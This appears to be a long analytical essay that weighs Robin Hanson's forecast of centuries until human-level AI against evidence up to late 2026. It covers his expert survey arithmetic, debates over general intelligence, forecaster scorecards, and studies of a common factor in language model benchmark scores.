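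The 2019 comparison was mostly between brains and programs that people write by hand. Hanson mentioned only briefly that statistical analysis of large datasets generates a few parts of artificial code. That approach has since produced general-purpose models, which resemble his description of a brain in several ways. A model stores what it has learned in the same numbers it calculates with. It has a limited supply of those numbers and must use them for everything, which favors compact, reusable representations. It does many calculations in parallel, and nobody can simply separate out the part that translates French. Unlike a brain, a model can be copied perfectly, and engineers usually fix its numbers before releasing it, whereas a person keeps learning. On Hanson's account of why brains are general, a system with these properties is a much better candidate for broad ability than ordinary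 software.

Hanson also proposed a test of his theory. He predicted that "code-cubed", his term for code that artificial code writes, should be even more modular than human-written code, worse organised and quicker to rot. His example was the output of a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into instructions for a machine. When programmers change the text, they run the compiler again and throw the old output away. In 2019 he had not found data for a proper test, but AI coding agents now write enough software to supply it.

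### Test scores and ape brains

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern early in the twentieth century and attributed it to a common factor, *g*, which underlies IQ tests. Believers in an intelligence explosion cite *g* as a sign that intelligence is one general ability.

Muehlhauser quotes an alternative explanation from Hanson's *The Age of Em*. If many distinct modules contribute to each task, scores on different tasks will rise and fall together even without a general ability. Hanson cites a 2012 paper by the neuroscientist Adam Hampshire and colleagues for this.

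The explanation works in a small model. People differ independently in the quality of 100 modules, and a person's score on each test is the sum of 50 modules picked at random. Any two tests share about 25 modules, so their scores have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. If each test uses only 10 modules, two tests share about one, and the correlation falls to about 0.1. On average, the correlation equals the fraction of the modules that each test uses. A psychologist who saw only the scores from the 50-module version would find a strong common factor, although the model contains no general ability.

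So the IQ factor could come from many separate modules or from some quality common to the whole brain, such as faster signalling between cells, since either would produce the same scores. The two possibilities have different consequences for progress. In the 50-module version, an innovation that doubles the contribution of an average module raises scores on half the tests by about 2 percent and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas improving that shared quality raises every score.

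Evidence from the brain could help decide between the two views, but Hanson's case in the book rests on one citation. Romeo Stevens, a reader of Muehlhauser's post, complained that the works Hanson cites don't support his assertions nearly as strongly as his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. The IQ factor also describes differences between people, whose brains are much alike. How far the scores of AI systems move together must be measured separately.

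Hanson's other biological argument is that humans dominate the planet and chimpanzees don't because humans gained the capacity to accumulate innovations by copying one another, not because evolution found some powerful new design for a mind. Here he follows other researchers. He told AI Impacts that human and chimpanzee brains look much the same in fine detail, and that a human who grew up without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. Such copying takes close observation, a knack for mapping another person's movements onto one's own, and fine control of the hands and mouth. Modest improvements in each could have carried humans past a threshold. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, similarly criticise what they call the "myth of the heroic brain", the idea that the processing power of individual brains explains human cleverness and creativity.

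If no special design separates people from chimpanzees, AI researchers have less reason to expect to find one. Yudkowsky read the fossil record differently. *New report*, the post announcing his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, interprets the growth in hominid brains as evidence that the benefit of extra brain size was itself rising, presumably because evolution was improving the wiring. Larger brains need more energy, so natural selection would favour them only if the extra tissue brought enough benefit to make up for it.

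Hanson's facts also fit the view that scale matters most. If a larger version of nearly the same design, with some parts emphasised over others, produced such different results, then enlarging a design that already works might be enough, without any new theory. Much of the knowledge people have accumulated over thousands of years is written down, and a language model's training starts with a large part of it. If the human advantage over apes lies mainly in culture, a machine can acquire a good deal of that advantage in one training run. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that a large community of diverse AIs that communicated with each other might advance faster through something like cultural evolution, though he pointed out that computers had long been able to share knowledge.

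### A theory, a design, a learning method and a trained system

People who argue over whether intelligence is "simple" are often talking about different things. They may mean an explanation of thinking, the design of a machine, the way the machine learns, or the finished machine.

| | What it is | In a large language model | What people know about it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of intelligence | An explanation of why some ways of thinking succeed across many problems | Nothing yet fills this role | Nobody has one that predicts in detail what a new model will be able to do |
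| System design | The arrangement of the parts that information passes through | Many layers of nearly identical units that relate each piece of text to the others | Engineers can describe it in a few pages, and rival companies use similar designs |
| Learning method | The procedure that changes the system in response to examples | Predict the next piece of text, measure the error, adjust the numbers slightly, repeat; then train further on particular goals | Engineers understand every step but can't say in advance everything the model will learn |
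| Trained system | The product of applying the learning method to the design | A very large collection of numbers | It works on many tasks, and researchers can explain only some of what happens inside |

Farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone understood genes. They kept seed from the best plants and sowed it again, and much the same method worked on wheat, dogs and apples. The method was simple, though its products were extremely complicated. A farmer in 1500 would have been right to doubt that anyone would soon have a theory of heredity, but wrong to conclude that each species would need its own breeding method.

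Language models are in a similar position. GPT-3 failed at sums as easy as adding one trophy to two others on a table. According to Alexander's 2026 open letter, GPT-4 could do such sums, GPT-5 could do harder problems, and an internal OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He also notes that the AIs that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast political events most accurately, often without specific training in those skills. Developers achieved all this largely by using more data and computing power and by refining the training, without building in a theory of translation, sonnets or fluid flow.

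In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson wrote that recent systems had performed impressively on a wide range of tasks using relatively simple designs and basic algorithms, with enormous models and datasets. He thought they were still far from displacing people in any substantial fraction of their work. He also conceded that architecture seemed to have a substantial influence on their performance, though not one obviously out of line with earlier AI. The concession is notable because he had said in 2019 that a large effect of architecture would change his mind.

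The models show that several of his claims about generality were wrong. He wrote in 2011 that it is very hard to improve many diverse capacities at once, except by removing artificial restrictions. Developers have since done it several times in a row. He wrote in 2014 that better learning would mean getting better at hundreds of kinds of learning separately. In 2019 he expected society to get broadly capable systems by slowly collecting many specific tools and abilities across the world economy. Instead, companies built a broadly capable system first and are now adapting it to specific jobs.

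Other claims of Hanson's have held up. Nobody has found a grand theory of intelligence, and he was right to doubt that one was close. He was also right that capable minds contain a vast amount of detail, though trained systems learn it and programmers don't have to write it line by line. His 2014 remark that good software ideas usually have to wait for cheap enough hardware fits neural networks well, since their basic methods are much older than their success. He observed in 2022 that the best models were not far ahead of the second and third best, which counts against the idea that one team will find a secret and get far ahead of everyone else.

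The surviving claims do little to support the slow scenario, which rules out a shared method as well as a unifying theory. Hanson argued mostly against the idea that one small team might discover such a theory, because his opponents' case for a local intelligence explosion seemed to depend on it. A shared method that many companies use, and that improves with money and computing power, matches neither side's expectations. It contradicts his claim that no unifying breakthrough would arrive, but leaves his case against a sudden takeover largely intact.

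### Pinker and Alexander

The same disagreement came up in public in September 2026, between the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI, but Pinker declined and published an open letter in *Quillette*. According to *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker dismissed such debates as a spectator sport and argued that stories of AI wiping out humanity rest on confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become.

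Pinker makes an argument close to Hanson's in a letter that Alexander quotes in his reply. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that people can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans and then superintelligence. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is "good at solving some problems but not others" and is limited by its need for knowledge that only observation and experiment can supply.

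Alexander answered that he needs no special theory of intelligence, only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He noted that Pinker had guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at simple problems, and had again doubted in 2023 that they would improve very fast. He also pointed out that researchers have found common factors similar to *g* in rats, in primates and, in a somewhat extended form, in birds. Alexander suggests that the general factor across species may be as basic as the number of neurons, much as an AI's ability depends on its size and its training data.

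Alexander also cited a second parody alongside Hanson's. In 2017 Ben Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a joke paper arguing that machines can never be larger than people, because size is not one thing. A snake can be dozens of feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble can have a large surface and almost nothing inside. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person, and nobody needs a theory of size to see that. Alexander's point is that a word that is vague in close cases can still be clear in extreme ones.

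The joke is a good answer to the complaint that "more intelligent" means nothing, but it doesn't address Hanson's question of whether one cause can raise many abilities together. A cruise ship's builders made it large in each dimension, and it would still be bigger than a person if each dimension had taken a separate century of work. Better evidence for Alexander's view is that several of the models' abilities rose together although developers had not trained for each of them.

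Alexander accepts that AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects further improvement to carry it past people even at its weak points. That follows if the weak points keep improving too. Showing that most abilities have improved so far doesn't establish that the weak points will.

Pinker's remark about observation and experiment deserves more weight than the rest of his argument. Recent successes in mathematics don't test that remark, because a proof can come from reasoning alone. In a drug trial, researchers have to wait to see how patients respond, however clever the person or machine that designed it. A general learner with every skill of a good doctor would still lack knowledge that no one has yet gathered, and in some fields gathering it could take many years.

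## Where does the figure of centuries come from, and how has it held up?

Hanson got his figure of centuries by asking a small number of researchers how much progress their own fields had made in twenty years, then assuming that the pace would stay the same. He didn't derive it from his theory of how minds work.

### The survey

Hanson began in 2012 with his own estimate and those of a few colleagues at the conference on uncertainty in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most there was a program that watched simple videos and wrote sentences about them. Human judges checked 2,247 video-sentence pairs. They rated the sentence true in 26.7 percent of them and thought it described something that stood out in the video in 7.9 percent. Hanson found this "actually pretty impressive" for such a hard problem.

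Hanson asked how far a field had moved in twenty years, as a share of the distance from where it started to human-level ability, and whether its pace had changed. He defined each field as people had twenty years before, to avoid the bias of picking out, in hindsight, an area that happened to do well. This rule also excluded any kind of work that nobody regarded as a field in the 1990s.

He kept asking until 2017, at workshops, at conferences and after talks, and added the answers to his original post. The last column below gives the years each field would still need if its pace never changed.

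| Year | Researcher | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and conference colleagues | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,980 |
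| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint problems | Past human level before the period began | No answer | None |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
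| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | No answer | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Analysis of large datasets | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

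Peter Norvig's answer doesn't fit the table. He told Hanson in 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. He also said that search engines were far better than people at finding relevant pages, but that answering deeper questions was still a long way off.

Nobody Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) similarly reports acceleration in only one subfield across the whole survey, but that summary is out of date. In AI Impacts' full table, four of the nine people who commented on the pace said it had risen, and two said it had fallen. All four reports of acceleration date from 2014 or later, and three of the four people placed it within the previous few years, about when deep learning was taking over much of AI. The later responses to Hanson's survey had begun to reflect a change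 that his 2012 calculation left out.

The sample was also small and haphazard. In a 2016 review of expert surveys, Open Philanthropy used "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a group chosen without objective criteria. Hanson himself had said from the start that a survey of senior experts in other areas would be useful.

### From percentages to centuries

Suppose a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years. At a constant pace the whole distance takes T/f years, and T of those have already passed. The time remaining is therefore

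years remaining = T/f − T = T(1 − f)/f

With T = 20 and f = 5 percent, this gives 20 × 0.95/0.05 = 380 years, and with f = 10 percent it gives 180 years. *The Age of Em* rounds these figures to two to four centuries for half of the subfields to reach human level. Hanson thought a broadly capable AI would need human-level ability in most subfields, so he expected it to take longer.

The formula is very sensitive to small percentages. A researcher who says 1 percent instead of half a percent shortens the forecast by 2,000 years, yet hardly anyone could tell those two amounts of progress apart. Taken literally, the answers imply that human-level AI would be nearly four thousand years away if it had to wait for the slowest field in the table, though Hanson never proposed that.

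An even bigger weakness is the assumption of a constant pace. A field that covers 5 percent in twenty years averages a quarter of a percentage point a year, and at that pace the remaining 95 percent would take another 380 years. If the pace instead grew steadily, doubling every ten years, the rest would take about 48 years.

| Share covered in 20 years | Years left, constant pace | Years left, pace doubles every 20 years | Years left, pace doubles every 10 years |
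|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 122 | 71 |
| 5% | 380 | 76 | 48 |
| 10% | 180 | 57 | 38 |
| 20% | 80 | 38 | 27 |

The longest forecast in the table is 25 times the shortest if the pace of progress stays constant, but less than three times the shortest if the pace doubles every ten years. So the percentages Hanson collected matter much less than whether progress speeds up, a question some of his respondents did not answer.

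### 372 years or 36

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's answers and to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, counting the years remaining from 2020. It assumed that progress continues at its average past rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson's sample gave a median of 372 years, which is the time remaining in 2020 for an answer of 5 percent given in 2012. The 2016 survey gave 36 years.

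Hanson's explanation for the gap was that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In an email in February 2020, he suggested limiting the larger sample in the same way. AI Impacts did so, and the median rose to 142 years, though only eight respondents qualified. Answers from the 38 people with at least ten years of experience implied 86 years, and answers from the 69 with less than ten implied 24.

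Experience could make this difference for two reasons. Most of the progress may have happened recently, so that newcomers saw mainly the fast years while veterans averaged them with slow ones. In that case the newcomers' answers were the better guide to the future. Or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Someone who says 15 percent after five years in a field implies a remaining wait of under thirty years, while someone who says 15 percent after twenty years implies more than a century. If people pick similar percentages however long they have worked, much of this pattern would appear even if they had all seen the same rate of progress.

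Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating, which supports the first explanation, as does what has happened in the decade since. Experience doesn't explain the whole gap, since 142 is still much less than 372. The 2016 survey covered only machine learning and left out areas that Hanson had included, such as reasoning by analogy and knowledge representation. If progress in those areas was also necessary and slow, leaving them out made the forecast too short.

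Respondents who answered for machine learning as a whole implied that it would reach human level in 32 years, while those who answered for a narrow part of it implied 44. A field can't reach human level as a whole before its parts do, so at least some of these answers were rough guesses, which is a reason for caution about both surveys.

### Constant progress from growing inputs

The formula has no term for money or computers. A commenter on Hanson's 2012 post at Overcoming Bias thought a straight line was a reasonable summary of past progress, because typical AI problems get exponentially harder and computing resources had grown exponentially to match. On that view, extending the line for centuries assumes that computing resources will keep growing that way too.

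Other critics calculated how much growth that would be. The computing power available to AI researchers had risen about a thousandfold in the twenty years that Hanson asked about. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ over 372 years, or 18.6 such periods. A more careful estimate assumes that the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years and that spending grows with the world economy at 3.5 percent a year, and it still gives a factor of 10⁵³. Training GPT-3 took around 10²³ arithmetic operations, so the largest training run in the 2390s would use about 10⁷⁶.

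For comparison, Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that evolution could have performed at most about 10⁴⁵ useful operations. Evolution produced human brains within that limit, so if the straight line were right, engineers would need at least 10³¹ times as much computation to do the same.

Hanson could answer that AI is held back by a lack of the right ideas, which no amount of computing power could replace. But that would fit poorly with his own remark that good software ideas usually have to wait for cheap enough hardware. He also measures the wait for AI partly in economic growth. If the world economy doubles every fifteen years, three centuries contains twenty doublings. He reasoned that if emulations arrived halfway through and the economy then doubled monthly, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months.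 His forecast is therefore mainly about how much input AI needs, because faster growth could shorten the remaining wait from 150 years to ten months.

The inputs have since grown much faster than in the period Hanson asked about. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from July 2026, Wiblin says the world's available computing power for AI is tripling every year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes a little over six years instead of twenty. If each thousandfold increase still covers only 5 percent of the distance, the remaining 95 percent would take about 120 years instead of 380. This isn't a forecast either, because no industry could triple its computing power every year for 120 years, but it shows how much the original figure depends on the growth rate of one input.

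The objection could also work in Hanson's favour. Chips can't keep getting cheaper for centuries, and investors can't keep increasing their spending faster than the economy grows. If progress needs exponentially growing inputs and those inputs level off, it will fall behind the straight line. Whether that matters depends on how much more input is needed, and if evolution's total is a good estimate, the amount is far smaller than the survey implies.

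Experts may also misjudge what a percentage of the distance means when the underlying quantity grows exponentially. Someone who invests $1,000 at 10 percent a year has about $100,000 after 48 years, roughly a tenth of the way to a million. Hanson's formula would predict more than 400 further years, but the investor needs only 24. If experts judge AI by its visible abilities, as the investor judges by the balance, their estimates of progress will rise sharply only near the end. Evolution is a rough parallel. Chimpanzees appeared after 99 percent of its running time, yet few people would call a chimpanzee's mind 99 percent of the way to a human one.

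### What an extrapolation can't include

Erdil cited Hanson's 2012 survey as an example of a method economists like, which is to extrapolate from what AI can do now and how fast that has changed. He thinks this method is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. It works badly for tasks that AI can't yet do, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from those.

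His examples are forecasts that treated the AI of the day as a guide to what would come next. Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over held that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems whose inner workings no programmer had specified. A later book described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, which suited the systems of the mid-2010s, but generative models followed. Erdil also reproduces Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics.

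Hanson's rule of defining fields as they stood twenty years earlier makes his survey especially open to this criticism. The rule prevents a bias toward remembering the winners, but it means the survey measures progress on approaches people had already identified by 1992, which did not include the one that led to language models.

Erdil prefers to start with the human brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and learns for about a billion seconds by the age of thirty, or 10²⁴ operations. The largest AI training runs passed that figure in about 2023, so he concluded that the missing ingredient was better algorithms. He assumed that the computation needed to find them could lie anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, between what people had already used and evolution's 10⁴⁵ operations. He estimated that the cumulative total used by people would rise a thousandfold by 2030, which gave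 about a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithms by then. He halved this to 10 percent because he had doubts about the model, then suggested that the true figure was probably higher, because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

Forecasting from computing power also depends on guesses, but so far it has a better record than the survey. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* compared the growth in computing power with several estimates of what a human-like mind might need, and put the likely date in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the report's premises have held up, including the claim that progress would come mainly from computing power, but the date now looks about twenty years too late. That error is much smaller than the gap between the 2050s and the 2390s.

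### Asking experts for a date

Instead of percentages, Hanson could have used surveys that ask experts when human-level AI will arrive. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) reports that Scott Alexander criticised him in 2016 for rejecting such surveys, which used validated techniques, in favour of informal ones that fitted his view better. The case for Hanson's choice is that researchers know the past of their own subfield, while nobody has experience predicting when an event like this will happen.

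Direct forecasts vary widely from group to group. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, lists a 2006 conference poll in which 82 percent of respondents said human-level AI was more than fifty years away or would never come. A poll at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 2040. The wording of the question can also change the answer. When the 2016 survey asked researchers for the number of years until a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, the median was 40 years, or 2056, but other ways of asking gave less consistent results.

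These inconsistencies are a good reason not to trust any single date, but not a reason to prefer the percentage method, whose results range from 24 to 372 years depending on the sample. For the 2016 survey as a whole, both methods gave 2056. Hanson's forecast is therefore long more because of whom he asked, and when, than because of the kind of question he asked.

### The pace since 2012

Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* is a useful baseline because it covers the years before language models. She studied areas such as chess, factoring large numbers and logic problems, and found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to about 100 percent as much to progress as faster hardware. The gains were mostly incremental, which is close to what Hanson described, and much of the progress depended on cheaper computing.

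The Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest measure for recent years, combines results on 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, from many subjects. Wiblin reports that it rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. From September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived, it rose two to three times faster, and the faster rate had continued up to July 2026. Tillman (2026) thinks this is probably because models learned to use extra computation while working on a problem to produce better answers. Wiblin notes that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

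A single rise of this size wouldn't bring the survey's figure down to decades. If a field that was covering a quarter of a percentage point a year tripled its pace once and then held steady, it would still need 127 years. This comparison is loose, because the index and Hanson's percentages measure different things. The figure would fall from centuries to decades only if progress kept accelerating or if the experts' percentages were too low to begin with.

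METR's task-length measurements, which now double about every four months, point to faster change. Wiblin gives four reasons for caution:

- The tasks come from software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and have clear specifications. AI is probably better at these than at anything else, because a computer can often check the answer and developers can use the result for training.
- Writing software is only one part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what staff at the AI companies spend their time on.
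- METR times people who have never seen the code before. Someone who works on that software every day might need as little as a tenth of the time.
- The headline figure is for tasks that AI completes half the time. METR's rule of thumb is that the AI always succeeds on about a third of such tasks, sometimes succeeds on another third and never succeeds on the rest.

By July 2026 METR's test also had too few long tasks to measure the best models. Even a good measurement wouldn't provide a date. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) points out that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an AI able to replace the programmers at an AI company, or whether any finite length would. Hanson's method, by contrast, had a clear endpoint in principle, but nobody could measure the distance to it.

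### How the forecasters did

Todd's scoring of forecasts in October 2026 used clearer targets. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he had predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53 percent a year early. Both forecasts were more optimistic than most experts'. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

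Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, and events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed it predicted. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for their six-month predictions would have done well.

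Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last or fall back to the earlier one, so he often chose a number halfway between them. Hanson's preference for historical rates is a stronger version of the same tendency. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, going from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Hanson makes nearly the same mistake in his formula, which treats the first 5 percent as one-twentieth of the work.

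Although the forecasters were too cautious about some things, most of them, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on total output or employment by now. A careful forecaster can also still give a fairly distant date. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that LEAP, a forecasting panel on which Todd also serves, gave a median of 2050 in its survey of April and May 2026. The panel set a demanding standard, an AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of a person.

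Forecasts have mostly moved earlier. FutureSearch, which tracks forecasters' published estimates, found that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer. It also noted that forecasters had moved their dates later in an earlier period, so some of the shift may follow the news. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports more revisions in November, after METR's study of progress at Anthropic. Erdil remains one of the more cautious of those who expect great change. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040.

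All of these dates fall within a few decades, whereas the slow scenario would take centuries. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), Stefan Schubert argues that people who distrust speculation and want clear empirical trends might once have had good reason to expect a long wait, perhaps as recently as five years ago. He is no longer sure that such caution favours long forecasts. I think he is right about the trends, though they are strongest in work that a computer can check. The panel's date of 2050 also shows that experienced forecasters still see a lot of work left.

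### Hanson's own dates

Hanson's published estimates changed little over the same period. In 2012 he gave at least a century, "and maybe a great many centuries". In 2016 he gave two to four centuries for half of the subfields, and in 2019 AI Impacts recorded much the same view as in 2012. His median of 2150, which also allows for brain emulations, comes from the article in *Return*. That article is undated, but the demonstrations it mentions suggest 2021 or 2022.

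Hanson made his most testable claim in the same article, where he said he would be happy to bet against human-level AI within thirty years, or before about 2052. The forecasting panel's median of 2050 and Erdil's of 2040 are both earlier. These forecasts don't prove him wrong, but some careful forecasters now give at least even odds to an outcome he thought very unlikely.

Hanson also named the sign he would watch for, which was AI's share of world income. The world economy spends far more on human workers than on machines, far more on machines than on computers, and far more on computers than on AI. Hanson wrote that AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, and that the time to worry about displacement would come once it was high. The share is still low, which supports him. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026 is about a tenth of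 one percent of world output. But the share is no longer rising slowly. If it doubled every year from there, it would reach half of world output in about nine years. Growth that fast is unlikely to last so long, and sales of AI are not the same as wages that people have lost. Still, anyone who waits until the share is high may get very little warning.

Hanson has written about AI several times in 2026 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, without giving a new date. In February, in *AI is Acceleration*, he wrote that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about the social impact of future AI. By July he was writing about how people should treat advanced AIs, which he regards as humanity's descendants. A reader commented on one of those posts that he seemed to have changed his mind, since he used to think such systems were decades if not centuries away, and asked him to explain.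 In September, in *Beware Othering AIs*, he described today's AIs as "young and immature" and suggested that they might need discipline now but could eventually be free. None of these posts revises or withdraws the 2150 estimate, and the titles of his posts from mid-September to late October are mostly about morality and cultural change.

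## Do gains on different tasks arrive together?

Hanson's timetable depends on fields advancing separately. In the slow scenario every field improves, decade after decade, but Hanson claims that a run of good luck in one is little guide to what will happen in another.

### Shared trends and shared surprises

Suppose a translation program and a program that reads medical scans each gain about 2 points a year on a 100-point test. In any year, either may gain a point more or less, for unrelated reasons. After thirty years both have gained about 60 points, and a chart of one score against the other is almost a straight line, with a correlation close to 1. The correlation is high because both scores rise steadily, but knowing that the translation program had a good year doesn't help predict whether the scan reader did too.

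The slow scenario is a claim about how progress differs from forecasts. Forecasters who know about the 2 points a year have already allowed for them. Likewise, if everyone expects computer chips to get steadily cheaper, the forecast for every field already includes that. But if chips suddenly became ten times cheaper than anyone had predicted, every field would progress faster than forecast, and the dates at which machines took over different tasks would all move earlier together.

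Hanson allows for one shared surprise of this kind. In the Overcoming Bias essay that describes the slow scenario, his first guess is that other rates of change would speed up along with an economy run by software.

During the long wait before that, he told AI Impacts, a success on one problem should change few expectations about others. Researchers in the 1960s thought that a machine able to play chess could surely do anything, because they had not met the full range of problems that people solve. He thought newcomers made the same mistake about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, whereas an experienced researcher could list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most real work.

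### A thousand tasks

The numbers in this example are invented. Take 1,000 tasks, and suppose that machines take over each one after 200 years on average, with a standard deviation of 60 years, so that about two-thirds of the possible dates for any task fall between year 140 and year 260. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the dates of any two tasks. Each date is then

date = 200 + 60(√ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·e)

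Z and e are random numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Z is the luck shared by all 1,000 tasks, and e is drawn separately for each task. The square roots keep the uncertainty about any single task at 60 years, so ρ changes only how much of that uncertainty the tasks share. If ρ is 0.9 and Z is −1, the shared luck makes every task arrive about 57 years early, and each task's own luck then moves its date earlier or later.

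| Correlation ρ | Years in which machines take over the middle 80% of tasks | Uncertainty about the midpoint (standard deviation) | Average date when 99% of tasks are done | Expected date of a second task, if the first arrives in year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154 | About 2 years | Year 340 | Year 200 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 42 years | Year 299 | Year 140 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 57 years | Year 244 | Year 92 |

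With no correlation between tasks, the transition is long. The date of each task is unpredictable, but among a thousand tasks the early and late ones cancel out, so the halfway point falls almost exactly on year 200. With a correlation of 0.9, most of the change happens within about half a century, but nobody can predict which one. The midpoint could easily come in year 143 or year 257.

Correlation therefore raises the chance that machines take over many tasks early, even though the average date for each task stays the same. With ρ at 0, machines have taken over about 48 of the 1,000 tasks by year 100, and the chance that they have taken over half is almost zero. With ρ at 0.9, the chance that they have taken over half by then is about 4 percent.

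Hanson and the chess enthusiasts of the 1960s disagree about the last column of the table. Suppose machines master the first task in year 80, which is 120 years early. A sensible forecaster should still expect the second in year 200 if the tasks are uncorrelated, but in year 92 if ρ is 0.9.

This model simplifies by giving every task the same average arrival date, so only luck separates them. But forecasters know that some tasks are harder than others, and a hard task may arrive long after an easy one even when all the surprises are shared. A large gap between what machines do well and what they do badly therefore does not by itself show that correlation is low.

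### Looking for a common factor in AI test scores

Most tasks have not yet been automated, so researchers can't compare the dates when they are, but they can check whether AI systems that do well on one test also do well on others. The usual method is to find the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between systems, and to report the share it captures. This average is the AI counterpart of the common factor in human IQ scores.

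The share is easy to misread when there are few tests. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, the best weighted average would capture 60 percent of the differences in scores on five tests, but only about 51 percent on forty. Even with five unrelated tests, it would capture 20 percent.

Early results looked fairly good for Hanson. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed published scores for language models, mostly from the time of GPT-3, and found three abilities, which it called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Larger models tended to score higher on all three. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so a change that helps one ability may harm another. The sample was small, and the researchers said the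 three-factor description fitted the data rather poorly.

Later studies with more models mostly found one dominant factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) compares openly available models before any training to follow instructions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses a public leaderboard. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, late 2025) covers a much more varied set of tests, including video, computer use and a factory-building game. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks how the factor changed as new models came out and reports the results of an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac.

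| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the differences captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together (33%, 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* | 77 | A broad set | Nearly 80% by one factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Tests created since 2023 | About half by one factor |
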